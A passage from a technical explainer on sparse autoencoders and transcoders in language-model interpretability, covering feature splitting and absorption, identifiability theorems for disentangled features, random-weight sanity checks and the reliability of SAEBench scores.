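The number of latents doesn't tell us how many features a model has, because researchers choose it before training. The Gemma Scope team also pointed out that many of its latents probably overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates an effective number of features. It takes each latent's share of the total activation, computes the entropy H of these shares, and uses e^H as the number of features. If 1,000 latents had equal shares, the estimate would be 1,000, and if a few dominated,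 it would be much lower. Dividing the estimate by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known answer. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it was about one feature per neuron or fewer, so superposition may be absent where features are not sparse. For real networks, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the SAE.

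### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, a single latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In one early study, a latent for apostrophes split into several, each for apostrophes in particular contexts. The narrower latents may reflect finer distinctions that the network makes, but the loss can favour splitting even when there are no finer distinctions. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, which have only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

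They also found splitting in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Which name comes first has only two possible values, but the SAE spread this information over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no apparent theme.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there and appears correct. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and found a latent that is active on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead. When they removed that latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 points on its scoring scale, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

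This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t a perpendicular direction for the word "short", both of length 1. Every "short" begins with S, so its activation is s + t. An SAE with the dictionary s and t uses two latents at 1 each, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. Now replace t in the dictionary with (s + t)/√2, the direction halfway between them. A single latent at √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The encoder only has to switch off the S latent whenever "short" appears. An L0 penalty, which counts active latents, also favors the second dictionary because it uses one latent instead of two, so switching from L1 to L0 does not fix the problem.

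Anyone using the S latent to find words beginning with S would miss "short", and the reconstruction error would not reveal the omission. In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent and rose with both width and sparsity. However, the tests covered only first letters and depended on thresholds set by hand. Narrowing the SAE causes the opposite problem, because an SAE with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together.

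Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are designed to reduce absorption. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first and second groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the latent for "short" is in a later group, it cannot replace the S latent when the first group reconstructs the activation alone, so the S latent has to stay active. On Gemma 2 2B, this reduced first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variance. The researchers' choice of groups also imposes the order from general to specific. On networks trained to play board games, where the correct features are known, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs.

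### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in a network, but not how the next layer transforms it. It can also use latents to represent variation that the network hardly uses. In one case Shi and colleagues report, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two latents for that direction.

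A transcoder has the form of an SAE but imitates what an MLP does. It takes the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + a sparsity penalty, with z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Transcoders make it much easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. Since transformer layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is the earlier latent's value times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. If the value is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. Only the value depends on the input, so researchers can compute the dot product once from the transcoders' weights and use it for all inputs. With SAEs, the calculation would have to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection would change with every input.

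The calculation treats the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why information moved from one token to another. It also describes the original network only as well as the transcoders imitate it, and studies disagree about how well they do this. The paper that introduced transcoders for this purpose found them as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 small and two other models, while the first Gemma Scope paper found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Part of the disagreement may come from how carefully each group tuned its method.

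Two extensions of the transcoder are now common. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, so the latents only have to model the nonlinear part of the MLP's computation. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one latent can represent a feature that persists through many layers. Researchers use these transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show which latents led to a particular output for one prompt and include extra nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The graphs can still be too fine-grained to explain the output well. In one study of addition, each sum had its own latent, as in a lookup table.

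### Releases since late 2025

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, combines most of these ideas. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million latents in some of the SAEs. They use JumpReLU with a form of Matryoshka training and cover both the base and chat models. Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest sizes, because the computing resources they need rise steeply with the number of layers. Google DeepMind's team notes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hopes that they will be useful tools for others.

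Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* for its own models in May 2026, with 14 groups of SAEs across seven versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. According to *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, they are TopK SAEs with k set to 50 or 100. They cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, with 40,960 latents per layer. It was trained only on text about coding, so it may lack latents for features that matter mainly in other kinds of text.

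## When the separated features are unique

A β-VAE or a sparse autoencoder always returns some set of features, but a different set, with the same factors mixed together, might fit the data equally well. This is worth checking before interpreting the features. Researchers call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions rule out such alternatives, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Without labels or further assumptions, disentangled representations are not identifiable.

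### Two factors and a rotation

It takes only a few lines to prove that the 45-degree rotation mentioned earlier leaves the latents independent. Suppose that an object's position z₁ and size z₂ follow independent standard bell curves. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

It depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

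u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A rotation preserves distances, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and u₁ and u₂ also follow independent standard bell curves. For any decoder that turns (z₁, z₂) into an image, a second decoder can rotate (u₁, u₂) back to (z₁, z₂) and then apply the first. Both decoders produce every image with the same probability, but in the second model, changing u₁ alone changes both position and size. Even with infinitely many images, nobody could tell which pair of coordinates had generated them.

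Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem affects any two or more independent factors that have probability densities. For every such set of factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. The proof converts the factors to Gaussians and back:

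1. Replace each factor by its rank, the probability of a value at least as low. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank by the number that has that rank on the standard bell curve. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each one now mixes all the factors.
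4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Only step 3 combines coordinates, and the other steps can't undo the mixing because they treat each coordinate separately. One suitable matrix is A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v has length 1 and none of its entries is 0 or ±1/√2. The diagonal entries of A are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ, so none of them is zero. There are infinitely many choices of v.

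For example, suppose position and size are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an image has position 0.9 and size 0.5. Step 2 gives 1.28 and 0, the 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, and step 4 gives 0.82 and 0.82. Changing only the position to 0.5 lowers both new coordinates to 0.5.

Transformations other than rotations can also turn independent features into new independent features. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) take points spread evenly over a square and turn those inside a disc by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre. Each ring of points rotates onto itself, so the points stay evenly spread and the new coordinates are still independent and uniform. Wang and Jordan had posted a theorem in 2021 that factors are unique if every combination of their values can occur. This example refuted it,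 and they then added an assumption.

### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment, because a theorem about all possible decoders might matter little for the ones that people train. They trained models with six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets, with six strengths of the penalty and 50 random seeds for each. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All models had the same architecture and ten latents, and the researchers scored each one on six measures.

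The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the seed. In many cases a run with a poor penalty strength scored higher than a run with a good one because it had a better seed.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether they could recognise good runs without labels, using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and the estimated total correlation. They found no clear pattern linking any of these to disentanglement. They also chose the method and penalty strength by their score in one setting, then compared a new run with a randomly chosen model.

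| Where the chosen settings had scored best | Share of trials at least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same measure, same dataset | 80.7% |
| Different measure, same dataset | 62.6% |
| Same measure, different dataset | 59.3% |
| Different measure, different dataset | 54.9% |

Only the first row is much better than chance, and it requires labels for the dataset in question. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a later classifier needed. The experiment covered one architecture and fairly simple images, so other designs might do better. Locatello and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a later version with over 14,000 models and eight datasets.

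### Why VAEs often separate factors anyway

The usual reply is that nobody trains an arbitrary model on arbitrary data. An inductive bias is anything in a method that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), written by the researchers who proved the theorem, grants that such biases may be enough in practice.

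One such bias probably comes from the encoder adding noise to each latent independently. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) works out the mechanism, which a linear example illustrates. Suppose one unit of z₁ moves the image three units in some direction, one unit of z₂ moves it one unit in a perpendicular direction, and the pixels have noise of variance 1. Given an image, the uncertainty about the latents has an inverse covariance matrix with 10 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the errors in the two latents are independent. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix has 6 on the diagonal and 4 off it, so the errors are correlated. A VAE's encoder cannot represent that correlation, and even its best approximation raises the loss by ½ ln(36/20), or about 0.29 per image. Training therefore favours the unrotated latents.

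If both latents moved the image by three units, the matrix would have 10 twice on its diagonal. No rotation would change it, so the preference would disappear. This bias therefore separates factors only when their effects differ in strength.

Allen defines disentanglement as a split of the image distribution into independent parts with one latent for each, and proves that for nonlinear decoders this is equivalent to two conditions. Different latents must move the image in perpendicular directions, and the strength of one latent's effect must not depend on the others. The encoder's separate noise encourages both conditions, but only on average. This explains why VAEs often succeed, but the 12,000 models show that success in a particular run is not guaranteed.

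### Extra information and restricted decoders

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older field that tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear, the sources are unique as long as at most one is Gaussian. For instance, two independent uniform sources fill a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, it stands on a corner and an extreme value of one coordinate determines the other, so the coordinates are no longer independent. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can also bend the space, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is then not enough to make the sources unique.

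Ghosh and colleagues list auxiliary variables as one remedy. These are extra information that researchers observe with each example, such as its class or time of recording. They help if the distributions of the factors change with the auxiliary variable. Suppose two Gaussian factors both have a standard deviation of 1 in the morning, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 in the afternoon. The rotated coordinates are independent in the morning but have a correlation of 0.8 in the afternoon, so requiring independence at both times rules out the rotation. With more factors, the distributions have to change in enough different ways.

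Pairs of examples that differ in one factor can distinguish a disentangled representation from a rotated one. If two pictures show the same object at different sizes, the disentangled representation changes in one coordinate and the rotated one changes in two. Neighbouring video frames can supply such pairs, so nobody has to label the factors. According to *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), this kind of weak supervision can also separate factors that are correlated in the data.

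Another approach restricts the decoder. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires different factors to move the image in perpendicular directions at every point. This rules out the turning disc, because neighbouring rings turn by different amounts and shear the space between them. With this restriction, the factors are unique if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

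Simon and colleagues extend the result to dependent factors, provided that every combination of their values can occur. In their example, a ball's position on a field can be described by its coordinates along the two sides or by its distance and angle from the centre, and in both descriptions the two factors have perpendicular effects. On a rectangular field, every pair of side coordinates is possible, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so only the side coordinates meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that the decoder is smooth and invertible, and that no effects appear only when several factors change together. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise replaces assumptions about the factors' statistics with assumptions about how they generate the data, and proves that groups of factors are unique.

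Although Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the impossibility result, the two are compatible because Locatello and colleagues allowed any decoder. The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether real factors have perpendicular effects, and some clearly do not. For example, a stronger lamp and lighter paint both brighten the same pixels of a wall.

### Sparsity and coherence

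An SAE has a linear decoder and relies on sparsity to pick out feature directions, where ICA relies on independence. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are rarely active together, so that most activations lie on two lines. A dictionary with those two directions can reconstruct each of these activations using one latent. If the dictionary were rotated by 45 degrees, each would take at least two, so a limit on active latents rules out the rotation.

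If there are more features than dimensions, the same activation can be written in two ways even when the dictionary is known. Let D be the matrix of dictionary directions. Two lists of latents z and z′ give the same activation when D(z − z′) = 0. If each has at most k active latents, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries. The latents are therefore unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a combination of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, so this condition requires a spark greater than 2k. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example add up to zero and have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one active latent at a time. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) uses a spark condition to prove that dictionary learning can recover sparse latents from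 networks trained on labelled tasks.

Nobody can check every set of directions in a large dictionary. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring signs. Any m directions are independent if (m − 1)μ < 1. For an SAE with 40 active latents, m is 80, so μ must be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But the coherence of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions is always at least about 0.033, so this guarantee cannot apply to an SAE of that size, which is quite ordinary. Some newer theorems place conditions only on the combinations of latents that occur.

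### Features that always occur together

Sparsity doesn't help with two features that are always active together. Write a and b for their directions and z_a and z_b for their values. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_a a + z_b b = z_a (a − λb) + (z_b + λz_a) b

Both sides use two non-negative latents and give the same activation, so a − λb is as good a direction as a. If the two values also keep a fixed ratio, a single latent can replace both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" for a tree and a sidewalk seen together every day, a word that stops working once a tree appears elsewhere.

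The same identity applies if only one feature implies the other. Suppose a is "dog" and b is "animal". We can then subtract any amount of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction without changing which inputs activate either latent. The "dog" latent could still reliably identify texts about dogs, but we couldn't be sure that its direction would work for steering.

A negative λ produces absorption. With λ = −1, the "animal" latent becomes z_b − z_a, which is zero whenever the two values are equal. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the narrower feature's value is sometimes larger than the broader one's, which would make the latent negative. That assumption failed in the earlier example of "short" and "begins with S" because both values were always 1.

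### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive an optimal solution for a simple SAE with tied weights and no bias terms. They assume that the directions of any overlapping features have negative dot products. The solution is unique and recovers every feature only in the limit where features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Otherwise, it can even change the order of the features' strengths. For example, if three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest of the three appear strongest.

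Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be active at once, up to a fixed limit. They also assume that the directions are nearly perpendicular and that features rarely occur together. When one of the n features appears, any particular other feature must appear with it in well below 1/√n of cases. The directions are then nearly unique, apart from order, scale and the splitting of one feature into several. Under further assumptions, they prove that a simplified version of their training method finds all the features. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent.

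Both results concern recovering true features, which nobody knows for a language model. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, instead ask whether two training runs give the same answer. They first prove that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can activate different latents, because when four directions lie in one plane, two different pairs can rebuild the same activation.

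Their main theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionaries and the latents nearly agree, up to order and sign:

- Both SAEs have a low reconstruction error on almost every input.
- The directions that are active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- No two latents always occur together.
- The values of each set of active latents vary enough.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it.

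Peng and colleagues study dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that a language model's representations are exact sums of at most K features from some "atomic" dictionary, and that every combination of K features can occur with sufficiently varied values. They prove that any smaller exact dictionary must then use at least 2K features on some input. A second theorem guarantees that an SAE with too few latents recovers every feature that is common enough compared with all the features beyond its capacity combined. This theorem assumes that no feature always accompanies another, though a third allows a hierarchy of broad and narrow features.

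### Whether real activations meet the assumptions

Some of these conditions are very strict for text. With a million features, the limit of Chen and colleagues is 0.1 percent, and "San Francisco" surely accompanies "Golden Gate Bridge" far more often than that. Broad features that include narrower ones, as "animal" includes "dog", are also common. The assumption of exact sums conflicts with evidence that some features spread over several interacting subspaces.

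Nelson and colleagues retrained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they matched the latents of two ordinary TopK SAEs, the average cosine between paired directions was 0.81. The overlap in active latents (those active in both SAEs, divided by those active in either) was only 0.40, or about 23 of the 40. Letting latents take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of the 40. A more powerful encoder gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data but only 0.38 on Pythia. All these SAEs had a squared error between 0.15 and 0.18 on activations of length 1. The theorem's guarantee is strong only when this error is small, so it may be weak here.

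Peng and colleagues report more encouraging results from two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis. In one model, the latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered at the largest sizes, as the theory predicts. Allowing more active latents in the smaller SAEs removed the dip, so too strict a limit on active latents may cause some feature splitting.

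These matches are evidence that SAEs find something stable in the representations, but the stable directions may not be the features the model uses, since SAEs of the same design share the same biases. Even when the solution is unique, training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs recovered at most 3.6 percent of the true features per run on artificial data, even though sparse coding could in principle have recovered them.

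## Testing sparse autoencoders against known answers and random controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well without having found the network's features. Researchers therefore replace part of the system with random numbers to see how well an SAE would score if it had found nothing. They also train SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose, so they can check the SAE's features against the correct ones.

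### Randomising the weights

The random control comes from work on saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed maps for a trained image classifier, then computed them again after replacing its weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same does not depend on what the trained network learned.

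A plain gradient map has to change when the model's weights change. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier Inception v3 layer by layer, from last to first, the guided maps hardly changed at any stage. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

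Some methods were hard to judge by eye. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but their positive and negative values no longer correlated with those of the original map.

The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and produced a different map for a random network. If the only object is a bird, a random network may produce the same map of the bird as a trained one, so a method may fail the test even when its map for the trained network is correct. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map that depended arbitrarily on the weights would pass.

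### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. They made some random versions by redrawing each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained one. Others were the original models before any training. As a control expected to fail, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated.

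They then scored automatically written labels for 100 latents of each SAE. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The reconstruction scores of the trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than to the control's. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

The sampled latents suggest why a random transformer can do so well. One was active on the word "papers", another on "small" and a third on "tasks". Even a random network gives each token a consistent vector, and a latent that responds to one token is about the easiest kind to explain.

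Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero for a latent active on only one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had a good number of latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels.

Alternatively, Heap and colleagues suggest, the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and D holds their directions. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse values along new directions. A random layer can therefore preserve sparse structure that was already in the language. In toy experiments, the outputs of a small random MLP were also easier to encode sparsely than its inputs, so random layers may add some structure too. The paper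 leaves open which effect matters more.

On this reading the SAEs didn't fail, but a good average label score still can't show that a network learned anything. Other data may better distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted far more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. A concept like a knight fork depends on the whole position, so it can't be identified from any single token.

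### Recovering features that researchers chose

With artificial data, researchers can check the dictionary directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the way the data was made. They then looked for the latent direction closest to each true feature.

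In the easier setting, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents makes training less likely to settle on a different dictionary.

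In the harder setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly every rare feature.

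These features were independent, unlike those of a real network. On a separate benchmark with related features, TopK again did best. But its advantage did not carry over to language models, where partly random TopK SAEs performed similarly to trained ones, as was also true of other SAE architectures.

### Partly random sparse autoencoders

For real activations nobody has the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could not fully learn and compared them with ordinary ones. Here the language model is always a trained one, and only the SAE is partly random. They used three designs:

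- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the thresholds at which latents become active and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The best of these controls scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single design matched the trained SAEs on every measure. The probing score came from a frozen decoder, which reached 0.69 only when its random directions followed the covariance of real activations, and the editing score came from a soft-frozen decoder.

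The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely related to a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test that transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5.

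The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with random directions sampled uniformly. The second column shows the largest component that training can add to each decoder direction at right angles to its starting direction.

| SAE | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | no limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
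| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | no limit | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is nearly random. They calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. The calculation shows that the decoder almost certainly can't reach a cosine of 0.8 with the feature's own direction by chance, but a cap of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. Let r be a random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, r and f are almost perpendicular. The direction

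d = 0.8r + 0.6f

has a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the cap allows it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Without any learning, the best of all 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. A soft-frozen latent can thus contain a substantial part of a real feature, plus a random component that other latents have to cancel or the model has to tolerate.

The editing scores fit this explanation. They fall slowly as the cap tightens, then drop to 0.56 when the decoder can't learn at all, which is not far above the score for an edit that does nothing. The differences between the three caps are within the noise, but the final drop is larger than the noise.

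The two decoder designs are also flawed as random controls because labelling and probing depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in both designs it learns freely. Only the frozen-encoder design randomises when latents are active. Its probing score was 0.64, and about 30 percent of its latents had a labelling score above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE.

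That is still more than one might expect from random weights. But with so many latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, as with the random noise that Joshi and colleagues scored. One good match is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

Across two models, three layers and two architectures, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 for editing, so a tie there is not very informative. The experiments show that the usual scores are poor at separating good SAEs from bad ones, but not that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

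### SAEBench and its audit

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used all eight of its evaluations in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents identify a given concept |
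| Absorption | How far other latents have taken over part of a concept from its main latent |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written label predicts when a latent is active |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute and preserves the others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |
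| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject and spares the rest |

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the tests of general quality by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and applying them to SAEs whose true quality was known. For the last check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 features, many of them nested inside broader ones. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by copying the 4,096 most common true features into it.

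SCR and TPP failed to measure SAE quality reliably. In a typical SCR test, a classifier learns from examples in which every doctor is male, and the score measures how much removing the gender latents reduces this bias. At the usual setting, which removes ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the score's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting. With 50 or more latents removed, the TPP score also fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

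Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but its scores levelled off too early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single common features with over 99 percent accuracy, although the average cosine between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. That range also suggests that SAEs can do better on artificial data than a recovery rate of 7 to 9 percent implies, though an average cosine and a count of close matches are not directly comparable. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

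Even the sounder tests are noisy. When Chanin repeated the older single-latent probing test on one fixed SAE, he found that scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. Korznikov and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap, about 0.03, between trained SAEs and the best frozen decoder, although they averaged their scores over three training runs.

Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and computed 34 scores, counting each setting of a test separately. Only seven scores reliably separated the four versions. Four of these measure reconstruction, and good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The other three were two settings of the newer probing test and the combined RAVEL score. For many of the remaining scores, a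 different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. All the SAEs were trained on activations from one language model, Gemma 2 2B, and the count might differ for other models.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that automatic labelling scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the labelling and scoring. An average over latents can also mislead, because the latents with the largest share of the total activation matter most when someone uses an SAE to explain an output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, weighted latents by that share and found that the most dominant ones were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

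### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds features that belong to the network, a second SAE trained from a different random initialization should find them too. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose matched latents between two SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30 percent were shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that the latents that did not recur still mostly spanned the same subspaces in each run. Different runs may therefore identify the same important part of the activation space but divide it into different latents, which would support claims about groups of latents but few claims about individual ones.

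SAEs agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. Latents counted as matching only if both their encoder and decoder directions matched. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28 to 47 percent.

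Most SAEBench scores barely changed over the same range, and some were higher with less data. In one loosely matched pair, the small SAE's latent responded to the word "average" and the large one's to mathematical formatting. Two SAEs can evidently score equally well on the benchmark even when their latents respond to different things.

### Massive activations

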